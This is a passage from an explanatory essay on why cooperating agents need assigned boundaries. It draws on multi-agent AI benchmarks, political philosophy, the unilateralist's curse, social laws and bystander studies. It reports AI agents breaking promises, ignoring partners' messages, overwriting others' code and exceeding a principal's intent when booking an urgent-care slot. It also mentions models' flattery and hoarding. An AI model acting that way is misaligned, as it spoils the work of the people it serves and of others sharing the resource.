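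Du and colleagues also report that Relic succeeded on 79% of all the jobs they consider fair, a higher rate than the GPT-5.5 team with a lead. This is weaker evidence, because the two systems used different models and Du and colleagues were deciding which jobs to exclude while they tested Relic. On the 616 jobs for which Relic had an official result, with none excluded as unfair, Relic succeeded on 63.0% and the team with a lead on 63.5%.

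Relic still uses assigned responsibilities. A rule that someone must review each change to shared code gives the reviewer a job, which passes to whoever replaces them. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave rules from one project to new agents working on another. Agents without the rules passed 25% of the tests, those that could read the rules passed 35%, and those whose software also enforced them passed 41%. The gain from enforcement probably comes from the agents' limits, since an agent that always followed written rules wouldn't need software to enforce them.

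Stronger models also seem to lose less performance as teams grow. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated physical tasks, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively steady, while a much weaker model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. Messages between agents generally helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a central view of the whole situation.

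So the gap appears to be closing, though more clearly for some models and set-ups than others. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were already available by the summer of 2026, so these results don't show how well this autumn's strongest models would do.

### What would perfect communicators still need?

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause. In 42%, an agent had heard about its partner's work but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent didn't answer a question. Agents that communicated perfectly, kept their promises and used what they learned would avoid all of these failures. This supports Hammond and colleagues' expectation that failures among agents with one goal will shrink as models improve. But the categories describe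 gaps in ability, so a failure in which neither agent did anything wrong wouldn't clearly fit any of them.

The three copies of Gemini that claimed the same task could have avoided the overlap by matching their names (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3) to the task numbers. Better reasoners might have done this without messaging each other, though such a shared rule is itself a way of assigning tasks.

Agents that communicated perfectly would also have to settle choices such as whether to use two or three decimal places. Either may be fine, but code that relies on one can fail if another agent uses the other. One message could settle the choice, as long as the agents knew which of them had the authority to decide.

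Sending even one message takes time, though this may not matter much. Suppose five agents each write one function per round, so twenty functions take four rounds. If they spend one round agreeing who will do what, the job takes 25% longer. On a job that takes a hundred rounds, the same discussion adds only 1%. So assigning parts beforehand might help good communicators very little on a long job, unless the parts keep changing and the agents have to repeat the discussion.

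Capable agents may also assign responsibilities themselves. Du and colleagues describe an incident that the company Prime Intellect reported in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was directing other agents, noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected that its helpers had made them. It then told its research advisers to read but not edit, although it could have let them keep editing and asked them to report each change.

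## Why would agents who disagree about what helps need boundaries?

GPT-5.6 Sol and its helpers were working on the same task, and Ruth and Sam both wanted as many swimmers as possible to survive. Agents with equally good intentions can still disagree about what would help.

Suppose Nadia and Owen take turns caring for Mr Hale, who has had a stroke and is still too confused to say what he wants. He can dress himself, but it takes an hour and hurts. If he does it every day for two months, he will be able to live alone again. If a carer dresses him, he will be comfortable but will always need help. Nadia and Owen agree about all of this, but Nadia thinks his independence is worth two months of painful mornings, and Owen doesn't.

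If the exercise works only when Mr Hale does it daily, and each carer follows their own judgment on alternate days, he will be in pain every other morning and never recover. Each carer would prefer to be the one deciding, but both think alternating is worse than letting the other decide. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

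One of the carers could have jurisdiction over how Mr Hale gets dressed. A jurisdiction is an area in which one agent's decision settles what happens, even if others would decide differently. Its boundaries matter. Giving each carer authority over everything on their own days would not help, because the treatment has to be the same every day.

### Would angels need a government?

James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995) observed that Marxists and libertarians tend to share this idea, and argued against it. By government he meant a part of society that claims a monopoly on legitimate force and has enough power to keep it. His morally perfect people sincerely try to find out what is right and do it, but they can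 still reach different conclusions.

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, summarise and reject Kavka's argument. Kavka claimed that even among good people, some will care more about a moral principle than about settling a dispute peacefully. He called these people uncompromisers because they settle only on their own terms. They get their way whenever they meet someone willing to compromise, so other people copy them. Eventually everyone becomes an uncompromiser, and only a government can end their disputes.

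Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose getting one's way in a dispute is worth 10. If both agents compromise, they get 5 each. If only one compromises, that agent gets nothing and the other gets 10. If neither compromises, they deadlock and get 1 each. An agent does better by refusing to compromise whatever the other does, so refusal spreads until everyone gets 1.

The result depends on how bad a deadlock is. If each side lost 5 in a deadlock, giving way to an uncompromiser would be better than resisting one, so some compromisers would survive. Nadia and Owen are in this position, since both think alternating treatments would be worse than giving way. Kavka's argument works better for people who think giving way on a principle is the worst thing they could do. Even then, the decline may not be permanent. In a note, Kavka allowed that over the very long run a population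 might switch back and forth between uncompromisers and "avengers". He modelled the avengers on the biologist Richard Dawkins's "grudgers", which help others except those that have cheated them.

Some of Kavka's reasons for government depend on people's ignorance. One is that a government assures people who accept a compromise that the other side will keep to it. People who knew each other's motives would need this assurance less. The political philosopher John Rawls had argued similarly that even people with a sense of justice need enforced rules, because they will do their share only if they believe enough others will do theirs. Brennan and Freiman answer that a contract could solve this problem without force. For example, an organiser could ask for $100 pledges towards a $100,000 project and promise contributors a refund plus a $10 bonus if too few people join.

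People can also disagree when they know the facts. Kavka thought morally perfect people could disagree about the scope of moral principles, the meaning of moral terms and how principles apply to particular cases. Better information would settle many disputes about particular cases. If Nadia thought the exercise had a 90% chance of working and Owen thought 10%, a good forecast might lead them to agree. But it wouldn't settle whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's. Nadia and Owen already agree about what will happen, so a forecast wouldn't resolve their disagreement either.

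Someone could object that Nadia and Owen are still ignorant of a moral fact. If there is one correct way to weigh comfort against independence, an agent that knew everything would know it, and two such agents would agree. Brennan and Freiman mention the view that morally perfect people would never disagree, but they set it aside because it would make their reply to Kavka too easy. Kavka wrote that, given moral pluralism, there is "no single model of angelic behavior". So whether agents who knew everything could still disagree about values depends on whether every moral question has a single answer. It is hard to believe that Nadia and Owen's question has one, because there would have to be an exact number of painful mornings that living alone is worth.

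### Rules without force

Brennan and Freiman call themselves ideal anarchists because they think fully just people would have no state. They imagine a camping trip with nobody in charge. The campers follow rules, some traditional and some agreed in discussion. When there is too little time for everyone to discuss a rule, a few campers suggest one and the rest accept it if it is useful. Then Sylvia says they can't count on each other's goodwill. Harry and Leslie get sharp sticks to enforce the rules and demand regular payment for doing so, and the campers form parties that compete for the sticks. The campers need something like a state only after they start behaving badly.

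Brennan and Freiman think Kavka's uncompromisers are behaving badly too, because angels would stop fighting if they saw that others had to set up a state to stop them. The blog post *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* says Kavka would have to show that good people may fight over their principles, and that other good people may create a state to stop them when no gentler method would work. It offers a bizarre case in which this might be true. A comic-book villain makes 95% of people believe that everyone else is a murderer who must die at once, and the remaining 5% can stop the killing only by organising a state. But that fight depends on a false belief, so better knowledge would remove this need for a state.

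Brennan and Freiman argue that a state gives any angels who refuse to compromise something else to fight over. A party that would reject an arbitrator's decision might also reject the result of an election. Brennan and Freiman admit that the claim that a state would make moral conflict worse is speculative, but they think the claim that it would help is just as speculative. Since coercion needs a justification, they would do without the state.

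Kavka argued that binding arbitration could fail among angels, because those who value something more than agreement or keeping promises will either refuse to promise or break their promise when the decision threatens what they value more. Anyone who forces them to obey is in effect a government. The problem is serious when someone believes that a ruling will kill an innocent person. It is much less serious in ordinary disputes, where good people will usually obey an arbitrator they have chosen, as Brennan and Freiman say baseball players and teams do over salaries.

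This dispute is about force, and both sides can accept that good people need boundaries. Brennan and Freiman say that a just society would have institutions, roughly meaning rules that structure cooperation. They suggest that without a state to fight over, opponents might "retreat to their own separate corners", but to do that they have to know which corner belongs to whom. Separate corners wouldn't help Nadia and Owen, because they are looking after the same man.

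One of their own examples of settling a dispute without a state depends on a boundary. A woodworker's saw disturbs her neighbour's naps, so he offers to pay her to take up painting instead. Suppose quiet is worth $30 a week to him, and she would give up woodworking for anything over $20. If he pays her $25, they are both better off. But this assumes she is entitled to make the noise. If he were entitled to quiet, she would have to pay him for permission to saw, and he would refuse because she would offer no more than $20. He gets his nap either way, but it costs him $25 a week if she is entitled to make the noise. The neighbours therefore have to know what each is entitled to before they can bargain.

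The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that even a society of angels would need law. Lukina traces this thought experiment to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and says both men used it to show that law coordinates people as well as coercing them. A rule giving Nadia the decision about dressing could coordinate her and Owen without coercion, provided Owen is willing to follow it.

### Why should anyone defer?

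Suppose Owen tells Nadia that she should leave Mr Hale's treatment to him because he has thought hard about it. Nadia can reply that she has thought just as hard. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant offered an account of why neither has to give way. Arthur Ripstein explains it in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*.

Kant thought people would need public institutions "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Ripstein identifies three problems these institutions solve. Without them, nobody can put other people under a new obligation just by claiming a piece of land, and nobody has to respect another's property unless assured of the same in return. The third problem is that people disagree about how a rule applies.

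A general rule doesn't determine which cases fall under it. If applying a rule always required another rule, the series would never end, so at some point somebody has to use judgment. Two neighbours may agree that each owns her own garden but sincerely disagree about where the boundary is. One of them may sensibly give way because the strip of land isn't worth a quarrel, but she has no duty to. If she had to accept her neighbour's opinion, the extent of her rights would depend on it, and the two would not be equally free.

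Yet the gardens must have a single boundary. Kant's solution is a court with the authority to decide for everyone. Ripstein stresses that the highest court can make mistakes, and that its decision is final because of this public authority. The losing neighbour can therefore still think the court was wrong and have a duty to keep to its boundary. As with Shapiro's plans, the ruling would be useless if people had to reopen the dispute to find out what it required.

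On Ripstein's reading of Kant, better knowledge wouldn't solve the problem, because the difficulty isn't that every right has an exact limit which people have failed to discover. Kant had earlier said, in lectures on natural right, that civil society would be unnecessary if everyone could be assumed to be just and had "the same insight into right and the same good will". Ripstein doesn't think this was Kant's considered position. The earlier view does seem right in practice, since agents who always judged alike would never go to court. But their agreement would be a coincidence, and if they ever disagreed, none of them would have a duty to give way.

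Kant's argument applies only partly to Nadia and Owen. Ripstein distinguishes it from arguments that begin with disagreement about the good life, and the carers aren't defending their own rights against each other. Still, neither carer's confidence gives them authority over the other. Someone with standing to decide for both, such as the manager of their agency, can give one of them that authority.

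Kant would also have doubted that a private arrangement is enough. He thought members of a voluntary association may follow its rules for as long as the rules suit them, and nobody is entitled to make them stay. If Nadia and Owen agreed to obey a retired nurse, Owen might withdraw when the nurse ruled against him. An ideal anarchist can reply that a good person wouldn't withdraw. This may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether Nadia would be entitled to insist that he stay.

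### When one mistake is enough

Boundaries can also protect people from honest mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can do something that affects everyone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead.

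Suppose ten well-meaning agents could each do something harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it helpful. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. Even though no agent is biased towards acting, the most optimistic one determines whether the harm happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

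Giving every agent a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken agent can then block a helpful act. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the act harmful, at least one will block it about 65% of the time.

If one agent decides for the group, the chance of a mistake falls to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting. That rule is as arbitrary as any of Goodin's appointments, and the tallest person may judge badly. A majority vote does far better under the same assumptions, since the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about 1 in 6,800. Under either rule, agents who disagree with the decision can keep their opinions as long as they don't act on them.

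This argument for boundaries weakens as agents learn more. If each agent's chance of error falls from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of the ten acts falls from 65% to 40%. At 1% it is just under 10%, and if agents never made mistakes, the curse would not arise. These figures also depend on the errors being independent. If each agent had a 10% chance of error but all ten always erred together, the chance that anyone acted would be only 10%, and a vote would not reduce it.

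Better reasoning helps too. An agent who favours acting can consider what it would mean if she were the only one of ten who did. The other nine would have rejected the same step, so her estimate of its benefit would probably be too high. She should therefore act only if the benefit looks large enough to allow for this. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a lone agent should act whenever her estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. On this scale, 1 is the typical size of an agent's error. Agents can apply this rule without talking to each other, but they need to know roughly how many of them there are. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise warns against thinking that the curse inherently affects all agents.

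Disagreement about values can produce the same figure even if no agent makes an error. Suppose all ten agents can foresee every consequence, and each has an independent 10% chance of holding values that favour the act. The chance that at least one acts is again about 65%, and telling them more about the consequences won't reduce it. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational agents can't disagree about a probability if they started with the same assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge. This doesn't rule out Nadia and Owen's disagreement, which isn't about any probability. Owen might treat Nadia's view as evidence that he has misjudged what matters, but if he considers this and still disagrees, he hasn't made a mistake about the facts.

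A vote tends to cancel out agents' independent errors, but when agents have different values, it shows only which values are more common. The same four people may then lose to the same six every time.

### What the boundary leaves unjust

Suppose the manager puts Nadia in charge of how Mr Hale gets dressed. He now dresses himself every morning, including on Owen's days. Owen still thinks this is wrong, but he has a reason to go along with it, because if he helped on his days, Mr Hale would still go through the pain on the others but wouldn't recover. The manager could have made the care just as consistent by choosing Owen, so her decision doesn't show that Nadia is right about comfort and independence.

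Mr Hale bears the pain but had no part in the decision. If he told his daughter before the stroke that he would rather be comfortable than live alone, Nadia's authority over Owen gives her no right to ignore that preference. If he recovers enough to choose for himself, the decision should be his. A boundary between two helpers settles which of them acts when they disagree, not how much authority either should have over the person they are helping.

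Owen may also have a complaint, because if the manager always sides with Nadia, Owen will spend his working life carrying out treatments he thinks are cruel. The manager could instead divide decisions by subject, so that Nadia decides about exercise and Owen about pain relief. But Owen could then prescribe something so strong that Mr Hale sleeps through his morning exercise. So each carer would also need a duty not to use their authority to undo the other's work.

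The manager could also let Nadia decide Mr Hale's treatment and Owen decide the next patient's. That would be fairer to the carers, but two patients with the same injuries and the same wishes could then receive opposite treatments because of whose turn it was.

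## How can boundaries between AI agents with different principals be drawn?

Nadia and Owen at least knew they disagreed, but AI agents working for different people can spoil each other's work without either knowing the other exists.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a set of 155 programming tasks. In each task, two developers, each with their own agent, make requests that affect the same software. In one, a function checks whether a name is valid. One developer wants it to reject accented letters and certain reserved words. The other wants an option to accept names with dots in them, such as "foo.bar". One agent rewrites the function while the other adds an option to the old version, and the two changes don't work when combined. A programmer who knew about both requests could write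 a single function that met them.

Mediratta and colleagues call the 85 ParallACT instances of this kind contradictory. The name is slightly misleading, because each has a reference solution that satisfies both requests. The instances test whether agents can find and resolve a hidden conflict, but not how they would handle a disagreement like Nadia and Owen's, in which one side has to give way. In the other 70 instances, which are complementary, the agents write parts that have to fit together. They fail if, for example, one agent's code returns a list and the other's is written for a different format.

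### Separate requests for the same code

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 produced software that met both requests. It attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary instances.

| Who did the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
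| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20–32% | 63–77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Telling the agents about each other raised the number of contradictory instances in which they met both requests from 8 to 13 out of 50, which could easily be chance. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss from dividing the requests between two agents, and the amount recovered varied with the messaging system. Three open-weight models, each tested with two sets of tools, showed the same pattern. On average, they met both requests in 60% of contradictory instances when one agent had both requests, and in 19% when two agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other.

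The agents could mostly do their own parts. When Mediratta and colleagues let each Opus agent run the tests for its own request, each passed them 98% of the time, but the combined software met both requests only 38% of the time.

When the agents could exchange messages, they usually discussed the right piece of code, but recipients never read about a third of the messages and read only about a fifth before they started editing. Even among pairs that reached a concrete agreement on a contradictory task, 61% made changes that clashed. Some pairs agreed on a sound design, but each agent left the merging to the other.

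Agents did far better when they knew each other's requests. When agents with this knowledge had contradictory tasks, they gave the contested code an owner in 85% of conversations. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. This suggests that ownership helps, but only about seven of the 48 runs had no owner, and the agents may have found it easier to name an owner when the task was easier.

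Taking turns worked nearly as well as giving one agent both requests, though agents often overwrote each other's work. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks, the second agent removed at least half the lines the first had added. Showing agents a record of earlier changes raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, apparently because they took those changes for failed attempts at their own task. The instructions told the second agent that another agent had already worked on the code, but not that it had done so for someone else. A note identifying whose request each change served might have prevented some of the overwriting.

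Mediratta and colleagues argue that turn-taking can't work for large groups, because each of a hundred agents would have to wait for 99 others. If each turn took ten minutes, the last agent would start after sixteen and a half hours. The delay would be much shorter if agents waited only for those changing the same function, but someone would have to know in advance which functions each request would affect. Putting one agent in charge of every request has a similar drawback, since thousands of developers would depend on it.

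The agents could also work at the same time and have someone else combine the results. Mediratta and colleagues tried this with a model that resolves conflicts between changes, and it helped Opus little. But that model had only about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Opus succeeded much more often in the hand-offs, where it had to fit its work to someone else's. A capable agent that knew both requests might therefore be good at resolving conflicts between them.

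### One appointment, two assistants

Two requests can be incompatible, however well the agents understand them. Suppose Ines and Ted each ask an AI assistant to book Tuesday at ten with the same physiotherapist. The only other free appointment is on Friday. Going on Friday would cost Ines $120 in lost pay and Ted $40 for a babysitter. Each assistant knows only its own principal's reasons.

One way to draw a boundary is by ownership. The clinic owns its calendar, so it can let the assistants request appointments without letting them change the calendar. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, points out that it is easier to restrict an agent's access to resources than to restrict everything it might do. If the booking system blocks Ted's assistant from changing Ines's bookings, the clinic doesn't need to anticipate every way the assistant might try to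 change them. Ownership also determines who may choose the rule for allocating appointments, but not which rule they should choose.

An assistant's authority can also depend on whom it serves. Ted's assistant may rearrange Ted's week, but it may not cancel Ines's appointment or pretend to speak for her. This boundary is hard to maintain if the software can't tell people apart. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people, and notes that chat software typically represents all human input through a single "user" role. An assistant may therefore mistake someone else's words for its user's. If Ted's wife says "Friday's fine" to a friend on the phone, his assistant might take this as Ted's decision. Even an assistant that never makes this mistake has no authority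 to decide between Ted and Ines, because the appointment matters to both.

Limits on types of action reduce the harm an agent's mistakes can do. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a system that recommends a change to a firewall needs less authority than one that makes the change. An assistant could similarly be allowed to look up appointments and reserve one for ten minutes, but have to ask before paying a deposit or cancelling anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise recommends stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. These limits don't prevent two assistants from clashing, since both may have permission to reserve the same appointment.

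When two patients' AI assistants want the same appointment, a priority rule settles who gets it. The simplest is first come, first served, which needs no information about either patient. But it favours whoever has the faster software, and a patient who telephones will lose to an assistant that checks the calendar every second. It also rewards hoarding. Suppose a clinic has 40 appointments and 20 patients. If each assistant reserves three while its principal decides, the first 13 patients take 39 appointments, leaving one for the other seven. Giving priority to the patient in most pain would be fairer, but the clinic would need a way to check what the assistants claim about pain.

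The assistants could also bargain. If Ted's assistant gets the appointment first, Ines could pay Ted $80 to swap, which would leave each of them $40 better off. As with the woodworker and her neighbour, whether Ines has to pay depends on who was entitled to the appointment beforehand. But each assistant has a reason to hide what it knows. If Ines's assistant admits that Friday would cost her $120, Ted's can ask for $119. The clinic may also object to letting patients sell appointments, because what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, and some assistants might book appointments only to resell them.

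Finally, the assistants can refer the clash to a person. Asking Ted and Ines may help, since one of them might not mind waiting, but if both still want Tuesday, neither has authority over the other. The receptionist has authority over the clinic's calendar and can consider things that no rule covers. But if the clinic had 200 clashes a day, handling them at three minutes each would take her ten hours. If a priority rule settled 95% of them, the other ten would take her half an hour.

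The clinic can combine most of these methods because it owns the calendar. If Ines and Ted were arranging lunch together, nobody would own both diaries, and their assistants would have to bargain or follow a custom both recognised.

### Laws that replace negotiation

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) asked how to keep robots programmed by different people from obstructing one another. A single designer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to revise the plan whenever somebody added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate or call on a central controller whenever two were about to collide, but they might then negotiate at every step or swamp the controller with requests. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are rules that designers fix beforehand and every programmer obeys. For example, if all robots keep to the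 right of a path, none will meet head-on, and they don't have to negotiate.

A law that prevents collisions can still be a bad one. In one example, robots move around a square grid, and the first law keeps them safe by making them all follow one long loop through every square. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot then needs 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it.

Their second law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. Robots can see only the squares next to them, and complicated rules govern the blocks between the streets. If the grid is large and has relatively few robots, a journey that would take a lone robot *t* steps takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, where *n* is the number of squares on each side of the grid. A journey of *n* steps can therefore take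 up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Each robot can still choose its own destinations and plan its route without knowing where the others are going.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any important situation to any other important situation, whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey the law. Each prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but also removes an option that an agent may need. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) suggest choosing a useful law that constrains the agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their abilities or goals change.

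Finding a useful law is hard because the prohibitions depend on each other. Driving on the right may be safe only if the law forbids driving on the left, but some robot may have a loading bay that it can reach only from the left. A designer therefore can't consider one action at a time. Even if a law only allows or forbids each of 40 actions, there are more than a trillion possible laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

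This difficulty matters less because designers may need to find a law only once, and they can take their time. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found that, when agents have few options in each situation, the search is manageable if there are few important situations and agents can travel between them by short, predictable routes. If any one of these conditions on the situations and routes fails, the problem is NP-complete again.

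The clinic could use a social law that lets each patient reserve only one appointment at a time. With 40 appointments and 20 patients, every assistant could then be sure of getting one, since the other 19 patients could take at most 19. But no law can guarantee Tuesday at ten to both Ines and Ted. Two robots can both cross the same square if one waits, but only one patient can have a particular appointment. A social law can make negotiation unnecessary when everyone's goals are compatible, but when they conflict, it can only determine whose goals are met.

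Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent would obey, and asked in their conclusion what would happen if some didn't. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational for the agents to follow. Ted's assistant might do better for him by reserving three appointments while everyone else's reserved one. The clinic can prevent this with a booking system that rejects a second reservation. Where nobody controls the shared resource, designers need a law that each assistant has reason to follow as long as the others do.

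### Passing authority from agent to agent

The clinic has to know whom each assistant represents to enforce a limit of one reservation per patient, since Ted could otherwise send three assistants. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that would help with this. It distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent particular permissions for a limited time. For example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She still owns the agent after the permission expires. Ted could similarly let his assistant make one booking before Friday, with a deposit of at most $100.

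Ted's assistant may hand the job to a second agent that specialises in bookings. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents such arrangements as a graph, in which each link carries goals, authority and accountability from one party to another. It requires each party to pass on only authority it has, so the booking agent can't receive a power that Ted's assistant lacks. Checking each link separately isn't always enough, because a spending limit has to apply to the whole chain. If Ted's assistant gives two booking agents a limit of $100 each, neither agent's limit exceeds Ted's, but together the agents could spend $200.

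*Overlaying Governance* also describes permissions that apply only under stated conditions, that let an agent pass the task on only a fixed number of times, or that require approval from several principals. Joint approval is the most relevant to conflicts between Ines and Ted, because most restrictions on delegation only determine what Ted's assistant may do for Ted. If a swap needs both patients' approval, neither assistant can impose a swap on the other patient. But either patient can then block a swap, so joint approval protects existing bookings better than it resolves a dispute over a free appointment.

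Agents can all stay within their permissions and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose Ted tells his assistant to get him in as soon as possible, and the assistant tells a booking agent to secure the earliest appointment. The booking agent takes one that the clinic was informally keeping for urgent cases. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that small misunderstandings can spread along a chain when each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or to refer to a person. They also observe that models' tendency to flatter and obey may make them less likely to challenge instructions, so current models may do this poorly.

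People also need to be able to trace what happened. *Accountable partial understanding* says that when agents delegate to other agents, the record must show what each was authorised to do and under what conditions, in a form a person can follow. From this record, the clinic could tell whether Ted had asked for an urgent appointment or one of the agents had misread him. The paper also recommends that people decide in advance which decisions agents may never delegate.

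### Rules from developers

The companies that train AI models can also set limits on how the models act for their principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with its models, and the users of those products. If the clinic built a booking agent with Claude, the clinic would be an operator and Ines and Ted would both be users. A single agent would then have two principals who wanted the same appointment, and the clinic could tell it which rule to apply.

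If Ines and Ted each had a separate assistant based on Claude, neither would be a principal of the other's assistant, but Anthropic would be a principal of both. Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave and says that any other instructions should be consistent with it, which limits what an assistant should do for the person it serves. The constitution asks Claude to be helpful while remaining ethical, and honesty is among the values it discusses. If Ted told his assistant to claim falsely that he was in severe pain, it should refuse, even though the lie might get him the appointment. A clinic that gave priority to urgent cases could then put more trust in what such assistants told it.

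A developer could also give all its assistants the same rule for clashes between users. But if Ted's assistant came from another company, it might follow a different rule or none. Even two honest assistants could then each believe their own principal was entitled to the appointment, and the clinic would still have to decide between them.

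## When should an agent act outside its assignment?

Assigning a responsibility to one agent can cause the neglect it was meant to prevent, because it gives others a reason not to step in, even when the work is going badly. For example, when a town posts a lifeguard, bathers learn that rescues are not their job. If she fails to notice a swimmer in trouble, they may all wait for her to act.

In a footnote to the lifeguard case, Goodin warned that giving one person a job may let others "off the hook too easily". His first example was the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. He wrote that none of the onlookers thought it was their place to get involved, because stopping murders is the job of the police.

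### Do people stand back?

The New York Times had reported that at least 38 people witnessed the attack, which lasted more than half an hour, and that none of them tried to intervene. Psychology textbooks widely repeated the story, but much of it seems to be wrong. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found no evidence in the archives that there were 38 witnesses, that they saw the murder or that they did nothing. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, one witness shouted at the attacker, and the murder took place inside a building, out of sight of everyone who testified at the trial. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, has sworn that his father phoned the police. CJR, a magazine about journalism, quotes a prosecutor who recalled "only maybe five or six people" who saw anything he could use. So Goodin's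 example fails, though his point about lifeguards doesn't depend on it.

The experiments that the story inspired have held up better than the story itself. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. Each student then heard what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure, stammering, choking and begging for help. That voice and all the others were recordings. Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, and others believed that one or four more people could. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student couldn't find out what the others were doing.

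The table's last column gives the chance that at least one person in a real group of that size would have helped. It uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is each person's chance of helping and *n* is the number of people.

| People who could hear | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that somebody helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
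| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to help when they thought others were present, but there were more potential helpers, so the chance that at least one would help was almost the same. The victim would still have waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought they were one of five. Only 13 students were in each of these conditions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

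Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, and on average nearly four did. The odds of help were about 1.1 times as high for each additional bystander. At that rate, if one victim had a 90% chance of help, a victim with ten more bystanders would have a chance of about 96%.

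Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as help, and their footage came from city centres with many bars. They also didn't test whether each person was less likely to help when others were present. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, so roughly three-quarters of them stood back. This may have been sensible, since four people can separate two fighters and sixteen would get in each other's way. Neither study included an appointed rescuer who failed, so they are only indirect evidence about whether appointments cause neglect.

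### Reluctance and uncertainty

Darley and Latané suggested several reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present. One is that everyone present shares the blame for doing nothing, so each person has less to fear from it and is more reluctant to accept the drawbacks of helping, such as embarrassment. Another is that a bystander who can't see the others doesn't know whether anyone is already helping, and may assume that someone is, which would make a second helper redundant or even harmful.

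In a game called the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to secure something everyone wants, but each person would prefer that somebody else volunteer. Suppose a burst pipe will do $100 of damage to each of five houses unless somebody calls a plumber, who charges each caller $20. The neighbours can't consult each other. If each cares only about their own money, each would rather pay than let the water in, but would like it best if somebody else called.

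Suppose all five neighbours call with the same probability. None of them can gain by changing that probability if not calling costs $20 on average, the same as calling. This happens when the chance that the other four all fail to call is 20%. Each neighbour then calls about 33% of the time, and the chance that nobody calls is about 13%. With only two houses, that chance is 4%, and someone who lives alone always calls.

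Now suppose the five neighbours are impartial and care as much about each other's money as about their own. One $20 call prevents $500 of damage, so they are much more willing to call. If they still can't consult each other and each calls with the same probability, the best probability is about 55%. The chance that nobody calls is then less than 2%, but they make 2.8 calls on average when one would be enough. Damage and fees average about $64 in total, compared with $20 if everyone knows whose job it is to call.

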